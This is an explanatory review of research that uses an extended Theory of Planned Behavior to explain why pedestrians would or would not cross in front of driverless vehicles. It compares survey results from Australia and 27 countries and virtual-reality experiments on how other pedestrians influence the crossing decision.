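# Pedestrians' decisions to cross in front of driverless vehicles, explained with an extended Theory of Planned Behavior

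## The crossing decision and the Theory of Planned Behavior

The Theory of Planned Behavior (TPB), developed by the social psychologist Icek Ajzen, predicts what people do from what they intend to do. It predicts their intentions from how they evaluate the behaviour, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they believe they have. Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt (2020), in *The Theory of Planned Behavior*, counted more than 4,200 papers on it by April 2020. Since about 2017, some researchers have used it to study whether pedestrians would cross the road in front of a driverless vehicle. They usually add factors such as trust and perceived safety, and they usually use surveys because most of their respondents have little or no experience of such vehicles.

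### What a pedestrian reads from a vehicle

A pedestrian wants to cross a two-lane street, seven metres wide, at a crossing without traffic lights. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, this takes five seconds. A car 60 metres away, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, will arrive in a little over four. The pedestrian has to wait unless the car brakes, so they need to work out early whether it will.

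Pedestrians decide whether to cross mostly from the car's motion. According to the literature review by Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, they first consider speed, distance, driving style and the gap between vehicles. If they are still unsure, they look to the driver for confirmation, such as eye contact or a wave. Some are also influenced by what other people at the kerb do.

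A driverless car has no driver to make eye contact or wave, but pedestrians can still see it slow down. How much they lose therefore depends on how much they relied on the driver's signals. *Getting in the path of the robot* (Kaye, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews several studies that point to motion as the main cue. In one, Wang and colleagues hid the driver inside a seat costume so that the car appeared to drive itself, and participants named its speed as the most important information for deciding when to cross. When Dey and colleagues asked people what made them willing to cross, participants named speed and distance. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues presented 55 people with a virtual automated shuttle and found that intentions to cross were higher when the gap was larger and when there was a zebra crossing.

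Losing eye contact and gestures from a driver probably matters most when the car's motion is ambiguous, such as when it creeps along at walking pace or has stopped but might pull away again. A car may be braking only for a speed bump, but eye contact and a wave together show that the driver has seen the pedestrian and means to wait. Designers have tried to replace these signals with external displays (eHMIs), which are lights, text, symbols or sounds on the outside of the vehicle.

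"Driverless" also needs defining. The engineering body SAE International sorts vehicles into six levels of automation. At level 0 a human does all the driving. A level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both while the human watches the road. At level 3 the system drives by itself under some conditions, but a human has to take over when prompted. At level 4 no human has to take over, but the vehicle drives itself only within set areas and conditions. At level 5 it drives itself everywhere and in all conditions, without supervision.

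The surveys mostly describe level 5 vehicles, whereas the robotaxis now on public roads, such as Waymo's, are level 4. Kaye and colleagues chose level 5 because they wanted reactions to a vehicle controlled entirely by machine. They excluded levels 3 and 4, where they said human and system share control. That description fits level 3, but it fits poorly with a robotaxi that has an empty front seat and would look much like a level 5 car from the kerb. The bigger difference is that a person in San Francisco may already have walked in front of a level 4 car but has to imagine a level 5 one. The 212 respondents of Motamedi and colleagues rated their experience with level 5 vehicles at an average of 1.67 on a five-point scale, then watched a two-minute video about such vehicles before answering questions about crossing.

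### Ajzen's theory

Ajzen built the TPB on the theory of reasoned action, which he had developed with Martin Fishbein in the 1970s. That theory had two determinants of intention, attitude and subjective norm, and it predicted behaviour well when people could simply decide to act. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) explains that intention alone does not predict behaviour when something stands in the way of acting. Ajzen addressed this limitation by adding a third determinant, perceived behavioural control.

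In the version that Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, set out, intention stands for motivation: how hard a person is willing to try. Its determinants are these:

- **Attitude** is how favourably or unfavourably the person evaluates the behaviour. For the pedestrian, is stepping out in front of this car a good idea or a bad one?
- **Subjective norm** is the social pressure they perceive to do it or to leave it. Would the people who matter to them approve?
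- **Perceived behavioural control** is how easy or hard they expect it to be, given past experience and the obstacles they foresee.

The more favourable the attitude and the norm, and the greater the perceived control, the stronger the intention should be. Written as equations, with A for attitude, SN for subjective norm and PBC for perceived behavioural control:

Intention = w₁A + w₂SN + w₃PBC

Behaviour = w₄Intention + w₅PBC

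Researchers estimate the weights (w) from data. Ajzen expected them to differ across behaviours and situations, so that attitude alone would matter in some cases and all three predictors in others. This makes the theory hard to refute with a single survey, because a weight of zero for the subjective norm is as consistent with it as three large weights.

In the second equation, perceived control is linked directly to behaviour, bypassing intention, for two reasons. First, perceived control affects effort. If two people are equally determined to learn to ski, the one who is confident of succeeding is more likely to persevere. Second, perceived control can substitute for actual control, which is harder to measure, if the perception is accurate.

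The skiing argument hardly applies to a crossing that lasts five seconds. The argument that perceived control can stand in for actual control does apply, but its proviso that the perception be accurate is a problem. Someone who has never met a driverless car has had no chance to learn whether crossing in front of one is as easy as they think. Armitage and Conner quote Ajzen's comment on such cases, "When PBC is inaccurate all kinds of possibilities open up". A pedestrian who wrongly believes that the car is bound to stop has high perceived control but very little actual control.

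Ajzen has also changed his mind about how control works. He originally expected it to strengthen the link between intention and behaviour, so that people would be more likely to act on an intention if they felt able to. Armitage and Conner found mixed evidence for this, with nine of the 19 studies that tested it properly detecting the effect. In the later summary by Bosnjak and colleagues, control also affects how much attitude and subjective norm count towards intention. The pedestrian models of Kaye and Motamedi use the simpler version, in which the effects of attitude, subjective norm and control add up.

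To assess the theory in general, Armitage and Conner pooled 185 independent tests from studies published through 1997. Attitude had the highest average correlation with intention (.49), followed by perceived control (.43) and subjective norm (.34). Researchers disagree about whether intentions predict what pedestrians do. In *How to Increase Urban Road Safety*, a study of violations at signalised crossings, intentions had limited influence on behavior.

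### The beliefs underneath

Ajzen does not treat the three determinants as brute facts about a person. Each one rests on beliefs, and each has the same kind of formula:

A ∝ Σ bᵢeᵢ

SN ∝ Σ nᵢmᵢ

PBC ∝ Σ cᵢpᵢ

For attitude, b is how likely the person thinks an outcome is, and e is how good or bad that outcome would be. For the norm, n is how much another person or group would want them to perform the behaviour, and m is their motivation to comply. For control, c is how likely a helping or hindering factor is to be present, and p is how much easier or harder it can make the behaviour. Each pair is multiplied, and the products are then added up. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

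Here are invented scores for the pedestrian described above. Likelihoods and motivation to comply range from 1 to 7, and scores that can be positive or negative range from −3 to +3.

| Determinant | Belief about this crossing | First score | Second score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | I would save time | b = 6 | e = +2 | +12 |
| Attitude | The car would hit me or make me jump back | b = 2 | e = −3 | −6 |
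| Attitude | I would hold up the people in the car | b = 5 | e = −1 | −5 |
| Norm | My partner would want me to wait | n = −2 | m = 6 | −12 |
| Norm | My friends would want me to go | n = +1 | m = 3 | +3 |
| Control | The car will show clearly that it is yielding | c = 3 | p = +3 | +9 |
| Control | I will be carrying heavy shopping | c = 5 | p = −1 | −5 |

Attitude comes to +1 on a scale from −63 to +63, which is almost neutral. The norm comes to −9 and control to +4, both on scales from −42 to +42. If the pedestrian then reads about a robotaxi accident and raises their rating of the likelihood of being hit from 2 to 4, the product for that belief drops to −12 and the attitude drops to −5, so a change in one belief about whether the car will stop is enough to make the attitude unfavourable.

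One weakness of the formulas is that the result depends on how the researcher scores the answers. The sample items in Ajzen's guide, *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, have response scales numbered 1 to 7. If the researcher scores the evaluations that way, −3 becomes 1 and +2 becomes 6, and the first attitude sum is 36 + 2 + 15 = 53. After the accident story it is 36 + 4 + 15 = 55. The attitude score has risen even though the pedestrian has become more afraid of being hit, so the multiplication only makes sense if bad outcomes have negative numbers.

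There is moderate evidence that the belief sums measure the determinants they are meant to measure. In studies that measured the determinants through both beliefs and direct questions, Armitage and Conner found average correlations between the two kinds of measure of .50 for attitude, .50 for the norm and .52 for control, which means they share about a quarter of their variance.

Kaye and Motamedi both ask about each construct directly instead of summing belief scores. Kaye and colleagues measured attitude with ratings on four word pairs, such as unsafe/safe, and norm, control and intention with two statements each. This is quicker, but it doesn't show why a person feels unable to cross.

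### β, R² and adding a predictor

Nearly all of these surveys report the standardised coefficient, β, which is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. If perceived control has a β of .40, then of two respondents with the same attitude and the same norm, the one who scores a standard deviation higher on control should score .40 of a standard deviation higher on intention. In a one-off survey, this association cannot establish that control *causes* intention.

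Explained variance (R²) is the share of the differences between respondents that all the predictors together account for. Armitage and Conner found an average of 39% for intention, and Kaye and colleagues, with 485 Australian respondents, found 46% for the intention to cross in front of a fully automated vehicle. The remaining 54% comes from factors the model leaves out and noise in the questions. R² can be high even in a sample where hardly anyone would cross.

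R² is also used to judge additions to the theory. Ajzen allowed new predictors if they explain a significant amount of the variance in intention or behaviour beyond what the existing predictors explain. Whether a predictor does so depends on which others are already in the model, as Kaye's survey shows. With attitude, norm and control already in the model, the researchers added age, gender, education, hours spent walking and personal innovativeness (a taste for trying new technology). Together, these five raised R² by .010, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then added the same five to a rival theory, the Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts intention from perceived usefulness and ease of use. There R² rose by .022, which was significant, mostly because of age.

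Fishbein and Ajzen's 2010 book *Predicting and Changing Behavior* sets further conditions for adding a predictor to the theory. The new predictor should refer to the specific behaviour and be a plausible cause of it. It should also be conceptually independent of the existing predictors, apply to many kinds of behaviour, and improve prediction consistently. Trust in a driverless vehicle is relevant to few kinds of behaviour. Perceived safety is not clearly independent of attitude, which already includes beliefs such as "the car would hit me".

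Motamedi and colleagues partly avoid the difficulty by having their four added constructs (perceived safety, trust, compatibility and understanding) act on attitude, perceived control and what the pedestrian takes from other people's crossing, rather than directly on intention. Beliefs have roughly the same place in Ajzen's scheme, so this seems a sensible reading of the theory. The useful test is then whether the constructs explain attitude and control, not whether they raise the R² for intention.

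### One behaviour, the same throughout

Ajzen's other rule is that measures of intention and perceived control must refer to exactly the behaviour that the researcher wants to predict, in the context where it will happen. In his example, a survey meant to predict donations of money to the Red Cross should ask whether people intend to donate money to the Red Cross, not whether they intend to donate money in general or to help the Red Cross in some way. Attitude must also be measured towards that specific behaviour. Ajzen calls this rule compatibility, but in the pedestrian surveys compatibility means how well driverless vehicles fit existing roads and crossing habits.

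In his questionnaire guide, Ajzen asks researchers to define a behavior's target, action, context and time before writing any items. His example is exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. A crossing behavior defined as precisely might be "crossing a two-lane street without lights, in front of a driverless car 60 metres away that has begun to brake, on my next walk to work".

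The surveys are much vaguer. Motamedi and colleagues define intention as a pedestrian's future willingness, ability and feeling towards crossing in front of a level 5 vehicle. This definition doesn't specify the car's speed, its distance or whether it is braking, which are the cues pedestrians rely on most. One respondent may picture a car that has already stopped and another a car doing 50.

Their attitude measure departs further from the rule. It covers whether level 5 vehicles in general are a good idea, would improve the transport system or would make roads safer. A person can agree with all of that and still not want to cross in front of one.

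## Attitude and perceived control as predictors of the intention to cross

### Crossing in front of ordinary traffic

By the late 1990s, psychologists were using the TPB to study risky crossings in ordinary traffic. Evans and Norman (1998), in *Understanding pedestrians' road crossing decisions*, described three potentially dangerous crossings to 210 people. They measured attitude, subjective norm, perceived control, intention and self-identity, which is roughly how well the behaviour fits a person's picture of themselves. These predictors explained 39% to 52% of the variance in intention, depending on the crossing, and perceived control was the strongest. *How to Increase Urban Road Safety* gives the figure as 49% for crossing on red at a pelican crossing, a British type with push-button lights.

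Most later studies of ordinary traffic also find that perceived control predicts intention best. *How to Increase Urban Road Safety* lists seven such studies, published between 1998 and 2016. One of them, by Barton and colleagues, suggests that pedestrians know crossing illegally is risky but do it so routinely that it seems easy, and that this ease makes it feel less risky. Another, Evans and Norman's *Predicting adolescent pedestrians' road-crossing intentions*, is a larger survey of 1,833 adolescents, in which the TPB explained only 25% of the variance in intention.

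There are exceptions. In Diaz's study of pedestrians' violations, errors and lapses, attitude was the strongest predictor and control the weakest. Xiao and colleagues found that the norm mattered most and control least for young people crossing on red, though their model explained just 10% of the variance in intention. *Applying an extended theory of planned behavior to predicting violations*, a survey of 153 pedestrians and 151 drivers at two railway crossings in the Paris suburbs, found that the best predictor of ignoring the warnings was how often people had ignored them before, followed by attitude and other people's approval. Holland and Hill (2007), in *The effect of age, gender and driver status on pedestrians' intentions*, found that the predictors' weights differed between age groups, between men and women, and between drivers and non-drivers.

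The meaning of "control" in these studies is also less clear than it looks. Suo and Zhang (2016), in *Psychological Differences toward Pedestrian Red Light Crossing*, asked 228 young Chinese adults about following two or three pedestrians through a gap in the traffic against a red light while about ten other people waited. The respondents were split equally among first-year university students, their former classmates in full-time work, and former classmates who were neither working nor studying. The TPB explained 43% of the variance in intention among the students and 55% in each group of former classmates.

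Suo and Zhang measured perceived control by asking how easy it would be to cross and how easy it would be to refrain from crossing. Almost all the predictive power came from the question about refraining. The harder people found it to refrain, the more they intended to cross, with correlations between .47 and .63. Ease of crossing correlated with intention at .23 at most. Among the students, difficulty in refraining explained 39% of the variance in intention by itself, and no other question improved the prediction enough to stay in the model.

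The scoring counts people who can't hold back when others start walking as having more control, although they have less command of their own behaviour. The researchers seem to have measured something closer to temptation. A lone pedestrian doesn't face that temptation when a driverless car slows down, and crossing in front of it usually breaks no rule, whereas much of the older research is about rule-breaking. The older studies still give good reason to expect control to matter in front of driverless cars, but they are a poor guide to how much it matters.

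### The Australian survey

Kaye and colleagues recruited their 485 Australian respondents through a commercial panel firm, Dynata, and through social media and university mailing lists. Some earned course credit and others entered a draw for $50 shopping vouchers. Nine in ten had heard the term "automated vehicle" before. They answered on seven-point scales, and the wording matters enough to set out in full:

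| Construct | What respondents rated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Whether crossing with fully automated vehicles around would be unpleasant or pleasant, unfavourable or favourable, unsafe or safe, negative or positive | 4.44 |
| Subjective norm | Whether people who influence them would think they should cross in front of such vehicles; whether people who matter to them view the vehicles positively | 3.53 |
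| Perceived control | Whether they are confident of being able to cross in front of the vehicles; whether crossing is mostly up to them | 5.01 |
| Intention | Whether they intend to cross in front of the vehicles; whether they plan to | 4.26 |

The attitude questions follow Ajzen's rule because they concern crossing, not driverless vehicles in general. One of the two norm questions breaks the rule because it concerns the vehicles. A pedestrian's family may approve of driverless cars but still not want the pedestrian to walk in front of one.

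On average, people felt fairly able to cross, doubted that others would approve, and had no strong intention either way. Intentions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.79, and the regression is meant to explain this variation.

Attitude, subjective norm and perceived control together explained 46.4% of the variance in intention to cross, and all three were statistically significant predictors. Perceived control had the largest coefficient (β = .388), followed by subjective norm (.317) and attitude, which was much smaller (.133). On the original scales, a one-point increase in perceived control was associated with an increase of about half a point in intention, compared with about a seventh of a point for attitude.

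It would be wrong to conclude that pedestrians' attitudes have little to do with their intentions. The two correlated at .46. But people who liked the idea of crossing also tended to feel able to do it and to expect approval, and a regression credits each predictor only with what it adds to the others. By that measure attitude accounted for about 1% of the variance in intention, the norm for 7% and control for 11%. That leaves some 27 of the 46 percentage points, more than half, which the predictors share and which nobody can assign to any one of them. (Motamedi and colleagues later found a much larger coefficient for attitude, which they measured differently.)

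The ranking of perceived control above the norm is also uncertain. Their coefficients differ by only .07, barely more than the standard error of the difference, so the norm could easily have ranked higher in another sample of the same size.

The two questions used to measure perceived control correlated at only .291, so they share about 8% of their variance. "I am confident I will be able to cross" is about ability, while "mostly up to me" is about freedom to choose. A nervous pedestrian may feel entirely free to choose and still choose to wait. Kaye and colleagues averaged the answers and did not report how each one related to intention. The confidence question seems more likely to explain the strong result, because it comes close to asking whether the person expects to cross successfully. If so, "control" here may be partly a belief about the car, since anyone who thinks it will stop has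 good reason to be confident.

### Two rival theories

Kaye and colleagues analyzed the same respondents' answers with two other theories. Fred Davis's Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) has two predictors, usefulness and ease of use. Venkatesh and colleagues built the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) in 2003 from earlier models, including the TPB and the TAM. The UTAUT predicts intention from the expected benefit, the expected effort and the influence of other people.

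| Theory | Predictors of intention (β) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| TPB | Perceived control .388, subjective norm .317, attitude .133 | .464 |
| UTAUT | Expected ease .338, subjective norm .338, expected benefit .116 | .436 |
| TAM | Ease of use .390, usefulness .279 | .360 |

The TPB performed best, and Kaye and colleagues recommend it or the UTAUT over the TAM for research on pedestrians. However, the TPB and the UTAUT overlap heavily. Both models used the same norm questions. One of the UTAUT's two questions about expected ease was whether the respondent would find it difficult to cross in front of fully automated vehicles, which could also belong in a perceived-control scale, and the ease and control scores correlated at .61. In both models, then, the main predictors of intention are a sense that crossing would be manageable and that other people would approve. Attitude in the TPB and expected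 benefit in the UTAUT add little.

The TAM does not include other people's approval, which probably accounts for much of its lower score. It also suits pedestrians badly, because Davis designed it for people deciding whether to use a computer system at work, and a pedestrian does not use the car that has stopped for them. It is hard to know how a respondent would interpret the single question about usefulness, which was whether sharing the road with fully automated vehicles "would improve my walking performance".

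The absence of the norm from the TAM also helps to explain why adding age improved that model's predictions but hardly improved the TPB's. Older respondents had weaker intentions to cross (a correlation of −.21) and were less likely to think that others would approve (also −.21). In the TPB, the norm therefore already accounts for part of the age difference in intention, while in the TAM the difference appears as an effect of age itself (β = −.126).

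Personal innovativeness followed a similar pattern. It correlated with intention at .29, but people who like new technology also felt more able to cross. With the TPB's predictors in the model, its coefficient was only .033, indistinguishable from zero. Gender was unrelated to intention with or without those predictors.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

Two years later, in *Sharing roads with automated vehicles* (Li, Kaye and colleagues, 2023), the same four researchers compared 456 pedestrians, 339 cyclists and 410 drivers in Queensland. The TPB explained 35.3% of the variance in the pedestrians' intentions, 47.6% in the cyclists' and 32.2% in the drivers'.

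The predictors ranked quite differently for pedestrians, with the subjective norm strongest (β = .411), followed by attitude (.237) and perceived control (.125). The pattern was similar for cyclists, with the norm at .416 and attitude and control each slightly above .22. Among drivers, attitude was the strongest predictor (.367).

Pedestrians had the lowest intentions of the three groups, averaging 4.19 out of 7 against 5.10 for cyclists and 5.01 for drivers. But the groups answered different questions. Li and colleagues asked pedestrians about crossing in front of driverless vehicles, and asked cyclists and drivers about riding or driving with the vehicles around, which is much easier to agree to. The lower average therefore does not necessarily mean that pedestrians are warier of the vehicles. The researchers acknowledge that the pedestrians may have pictured a riskier situation.

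At least 87% of the "pedestrians" were also car users, because Li and colleagues divided people who had used a car but no bicycle in the past year between the driver and pedestrian questionnaires. The division can't have been random in practice. The drivers averaged 43 years of age and the pedestrians 36, and the few pedestrians without a car could not account for that gap even if they had all been 18. A random division would have made the comparison close to an experiment on the effect of the question.

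Within each group, people who felt more control had somewhat stronger intentions. But pedestrians reported more control than drivers (5.23 against 4.24) and had weaker intentions, so feeling able to cross is not enough to make people want to.

Li and colleagues, who were mainly interested in risky habits, asked how often people broke traffic rules, made mistakes or took extra care, and used the answers to sort each group into lower-risk and higher-risk members. Higher-risk cyclists and drivers were less willing to share the road with driverless vehicles. Higher-risk pedestrians were about as willing as lower-risk ones to cross in front of a driverless car (β = −.014). At the French railway crossings, by contrast, past violations were the best predictor. The difference makes sense if people don't see crossing in front of a driverless car as a violation.

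### The same pedestrians, probably

If two independent surveys of Australian pedestrians disagreed about the most important predictor, that would be a real puzzle about pedestrians. These two are probably not independent. They have the same ethics approval number, the same panel firm, the same seeding grant and the same prize draw of ten $50 vouchers. The respondents look alike too:

| | Kaye and colleagues | Li and colleagues, pedestrians |
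|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 485 | 456 |
| Average age (standard deviation) | 35.3 (16.4) | 36.1 (16.4) |
| Youngest and oldest | 18 and 85 | 18 and 85 |
| Hours walked a week (standard deviation) | 4.04 (4.19) | 4.0 (4.2) |
| School only | 196 | 175 |
| Certificate or diploma | 133 | 130 |
| Bachelor's degree | 109 | 104 |
| Master's degree or higher | 44 | 47 |
| Average attitude | 4.44 | 4.40 |
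| Average intention | 4.26 | 4.19 |
| β for attitude | .133 | .237 |
| β for subjective norm | .317 | .411 |
| β for perceived control | .388 | .125 |
| R² | .464 | .353 |

Li and colleagues probably reused most of the earlier pedestrian sample after stricter cleaning. They discarded incomplete questionnaires and any that took less than five minutes or more than forty. Reuse would also explain why their pedestrians were so much younger than their drivers, since the earlier recruitment included students taking part for course credit. However, the smaller sample has three more people with a master's degree than the larger one, which may or may not be because three people in the larger sample left the education question blank. Neither paper mentions an overlap, but the inference is strong enough that the two should count as one body of evidence until someone shows otherwise.

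Chance is unlikely to explain why the strongest predictor changes. The coefficient for perceived control fell from .388 to .125, a drop of more than four standard errors even if the samples were entirely separate, and chance differences between overlapping samples should be smaller.

The two papers probably used different control questions. Kaye and colleagues used two, which correlated at .291. Li and colleagues also used two, and report a Cronbach's alpha of .735. Alpha measures how closely the items in a scale agree, and a value of .735 implies a correlation of about .58 between two items. Removing some 30 careless respondents is unlikely to double a correlation. Kaye and colleagues note that they reported only the measures relevant to their paper, so the questionnaire may well have contained other control questions.

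The explained variance is consistent with this. In the earlier model, control uniquely explained 11 percentage points of the variance in intention. Without them, the R² would fall from .464 to about .35, almost exactly that of the later model. It is as if the researchers had replaced the old control score with one much less related to intention. The norm and attitude would then account for some of the variance they used to share with the old score, which would help to explain why both of their coefficients rose.

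The difference between the two papers' results, control mattering most in one and approval in the other, more likely comes from the questionnaires, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a difference between pedestrians. Whether perceived control is the strongest or weakest predictor seems to depend on which two questions measure it, and the question about confidence in being able to cross may make the difference.

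### Twenty-seven countries

The survey that covers the most countries has the weakest connection to the theory. For *Application of the Theory of Planned Behavior in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Hafeez, Sheikh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 981 people in 27 countries between February and May 2021, in English, Arabic and Urdu. They excluded 16 people who failed check questions and analysed the remaining 965 responses. Three quarters of the respondents were men. Two thirds of the respondents lived in Asia, and more than a third of the total were in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia.

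Attitude, norm and control explained 25.6% of the variance in intention, much less than in Australia. The norm had the largest coefficient (β = .350), and attitude (.172) and control (.167) were about equal. One table in Hafeez and colleagues' paper swaps the figures for the norm and control, which would make control the strongest predictor, but the correlations they report fit only the coefficients given here.

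In principle, this study tests more of the theory than the Australian one, because it covers behaviour as well as intention. Perceived control (.355) and intention (.251) together explained 25% of the variance in self-reported behaviour. But no one observed the behaviour itself, and it is doubtful that the questions measured Ajzen's constructs.

Hafeez and colleagues define perceived control as "affordability, safety, and appropriate communication mode". Affordability seems out of place here, since crossing in front of a car costs nothing. They include socio-demographic characteristics, driving habits and awareness in the subjective norm, along with social norms, but age, for example, is not a belief about what other people want you to do. They define attitude to include the surrounding context, visual communication with drivers, the person's psychological state and the habit of obeying traffic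 rules. Some of these might influence an attitude towards crossing, but none of them is an evaluation of it.

A respondent could therefore score high on "control" without feeling any more able to cross. Hafeez and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which groups questions by how their answers correlate, and matched the five resulting groups to the theory's five constructs. The analysis can't show that the questions in a group measure perceived behavioural control, and readers can't check because the paper doesn't print the questions.

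The four intention questions averaged between 4.64 and 4.75 on a five-point scale, with nearly everyone giving the top answer or the one below it. This leaves few differences between people for any theory to explain, which may be part of the reason for the low R². It is also unclear what they were agreeing to. This much agreement would be surprising if the questions had asked about stepping out in front of a driverless car, given that the Australians averaged close to the middle of their scale.

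In the TPB, other people's approval (the subjective norm) affects behaviour through intention. Hafeez and colleagues did not check this, but their data make it possible to do so. Their coefficients imply that the norm should correlate with behaviour at about .24, including the effect of its overlap with perceived control. The actual correlation was .51, higher than the correlation between intention and behaviour (.37). Either social influence affects behaviour without going through intention, or the norm and behaviour questions partly measure the same habits. The wording of the questions would be needed to tell which.

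## From other people's approval to other people's behaviour

The subjective norm concerns the approval of people who matter to a pedestrian, such as a partner or parents. These people may have views about walking in front of a driverless car, but they are rarely at the kerb when one approaches. The people at the kerb are mostly strangers, and a pedestrian learns only whether they step out or wait. Some researchers have therefore replaced the subjective norm with social information, meaning what a pedestrian infers from the crossing behaviour of others nearby.

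### The case for replacing the norm

*Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Muldoon and Motamedi, 2024) proposed an early version of the extended model that Motamedi and colleagues tested a year later. The early version included a social norm, which had no significant relationship with any other part of the model. Motamedi and colleagues suggest that pedestrians at the kerb have to decide quickly and want information about the traffic, so they consider what others are doing rather than what others will think of them. The researchers redefined the factor as the impact of other pedestrians' crossing decisions on one's own, and in their survey it was a significant but weak predictor of intention (β = .115).

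One null result is a weak reason to drop the norm, which was among the strongest predictors of intention in studies by Kaye and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Hafeez and colleagues. A questionnaire study of risky crossings, *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022), also found that all the theory's constructs predicted intention.

Marcus and colleagues' definition of the norm may explain the difference. They defined it as "how strongly a pedestrian values the opinions of those important to them". This covers only the motivation to comply in Ajzen's formula and leaves out what those people would want the pedestrian to do. Two respondents who both care a great deal about what their mothers think would get the same high score, even if one mother would approve of the crossing and the other would strongly disapprove. If the questions followed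 this definition, it is no surprise that the answers were unrelated to intention.

The positive results also have a weakness. Few families have discussed walking in front of a driverless car, so respondents have to guess what the people close to them would say. Someone who is happy to cross may assume that their friends would approve, which would produce a correlation between norm and intention even without social pressure.

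Social information, as Motamedi and colleagues define it, has much the same gap as the norm it replaced. It measures how far other people's decisions affect a respondent, but not what those people decide. An easily swayed pedestrian will copy others whether they cross or wait, so being easily swayed has no obvious reason to raise the intention to cross. The researchers predicted a positive relationship between the two and found one, perhaps because respondents pictured other people crossing. A question that described the others' behaviour, as Suo and Zhang did with two or three pedestrians walking against a red light, would remove the ambiguity.

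A researcher doesn't have to choose between other people's approval and their behaviour. Fishbein and Ajzen's 2010 book already defines the norm to include both beliefs about what other people approve of and beliefs about what they do, which psychologists call descriptive norms. Social information is narrower than a descriptive norm because it comes only from the people present at that moment. A survey could easily measure perceived approval, descriptive norms and social information.

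### Other people at ordinary crossings

Motamedi and colleagues cite three studies of ordinary traffic to support the new factor, but only one is about following other people across the road.

Faria, Krause and Krause (2010), in *Collective behavior in road crossing pedestrians*, watched people cross a busy urban road and recorded where each person stood and the order in which they left. When someone started to cross, the people standing next to them tended to cross before the others did. Men were more likely than women to follow.

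Rosenbloom (2009), in *Crossing at a red light*, observed 1,392 pedestrians at one crossing between 7:30 and 8:30 a.m. Those who arrived on red were more likely to cross before the light changed when fewer people were waiting at the kerb. Rosenbloom discusses this in terms of social control, meaning people's reluctance to break a rule in front of others. Social control is much closer to the subjective norm than to social information, although the disapproval comes from strangers. But people who wait also set an example for others to copy, and counting them can't separate the two effects. If social control explains the result, it may matter less when a driverless car is yielding, since crossing in front of it usually breaks no rule.

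The third study concerns what friends say. In *The Effects of Peer Influence on Adolescent Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, Pfeffer and Hunter (2013) showed 80 people aged 16 to 18 ten short videos of road-crossing sites, five relatively safe and five dangerous, and asked whether each site was safe. Twenty participants worked alone, 20 had a silent friend sitting behind them, and 40 had a friend whom the researchers had briefed to comment. Half of the briefed friends encouraged correct judgements and half encouraged wrong ones, prompted by the experimenter's coloured cards, which the participant couldn't see.

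The comments influenced participants in an unexpected way. Participants with a cautious friend recognised more of the dangerous sites than any other group. Those with a misleading friend recognised fewer of the safe sites, so the friend had talked them out of crossing where it was safe. At the dangerous sites, misleading friends made no significant difference compared with a silent friend or no friend. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, its clearest results are that friends can make adolescents more cautious, sometimes needlessly. Neither the friends nor the participants actually crossed a road in the experiment.

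Later findings on young people are also mixed, and the danger of crossing in company seems to depend on who the companions are. In *The more peers are present, the more adventurous?* (2024), adolescents intended to behave more safely in traffic with peers present than without them, but less safely when crossing with peers they knew than with peers they didn't. In *How Does Crossing Roads with Friends Impact Risk Taking* (2019), 96 people, some aged 12 and the rest adults, walked across a simulated lane of continuous traffic 30 times, alone or with a friend. Pairs of 12-year-olds took more risks than pairs of adults.

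### Copying a neighbour or seeing the same gap

Two strangers are waiting to cross. When a gap opens in the traffic, one steps off the kerb, and the other steps off half a second later. The second may have copied the first or reacted more slowly to the same gap, and roadside video would look the same either way.

Faria and colleagues' comparison of neighbours with everyone else is a partial answer. If people responded only to the gap, it shouldn't matter whether they stood beside the first person to leave or several metres away. But friends stand together and set off together, and people standing side by side have the same view of the road. Some people also started to cross behind others and then went back to the kerb, which is more telling. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, read this as people following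 first and judging the danger for themselves afterwards. Turning back is hard to explain if they had all checked the gap before leaving, although some may have misjudged it.

Rosenbloom's result has a similar problem. Heavy traffic keeps people waiting at the kerb and makes crossing on red harder, so people in larger crowds could be less likely to cross on red even if nobody paid attention to anyone else.

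Pelé and colleagues filmed crossings at three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. Sometimes a few pedestrians crossed on red and others followed just as the light turned green. The researchers had to discard these cases because they could not tell whether the followers were responding to the first pedestrians or to the light.

Among the 5,445 crossings kept in the data, 41.9% of those in Strasbourg were on red, compared with 2.1% in Nagoya. Other people's behaviour influenced pedestrians in both cities, and the Japanese conformed more overall. But they were only half as likely as the French to be influenced by others when crossing on red. So people who readily follow others may stop doing so when those others break a rule.

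### Scripted companions and driverless cars

An experimenter can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the other pedestrians will do. If the same car approaches in the same way and only the other pedestrians' behaviour changes, that change must be the cause of any difference in what participants do. Virtual reality makes this easy, and safe even when the other pedestrians walk out in front of a car that isn't stopping.

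In most experiments with driverless vehicles, participants have crossed without other people present. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), which tested external displays on multi-lane streets, still had participants cross alone and lists this among its limitations. A few experiments since 2024 have included other people.

Huebner, Stockmann and Bengler (2025), in *Crossing the line*, put 44 people in virtual reality with a group of pedestrians and a driverless vehicle that had an external display. When the group began to cross, participants crossed earlier and more confidently. This saved time when the vehicle was stopping, but participants also followed the group early when the vehicle was about to drive past, which was dangerous. Almost three quarters of participants said afterwards that the group had influenced them.

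Participants' trust in driverless vehicles rose over the session, but it was essentially the same whatever the group did. The group still changed what participants did, so it must have influenced them through something other than trust. This matters for any model in which trust shapes the decision to cross.

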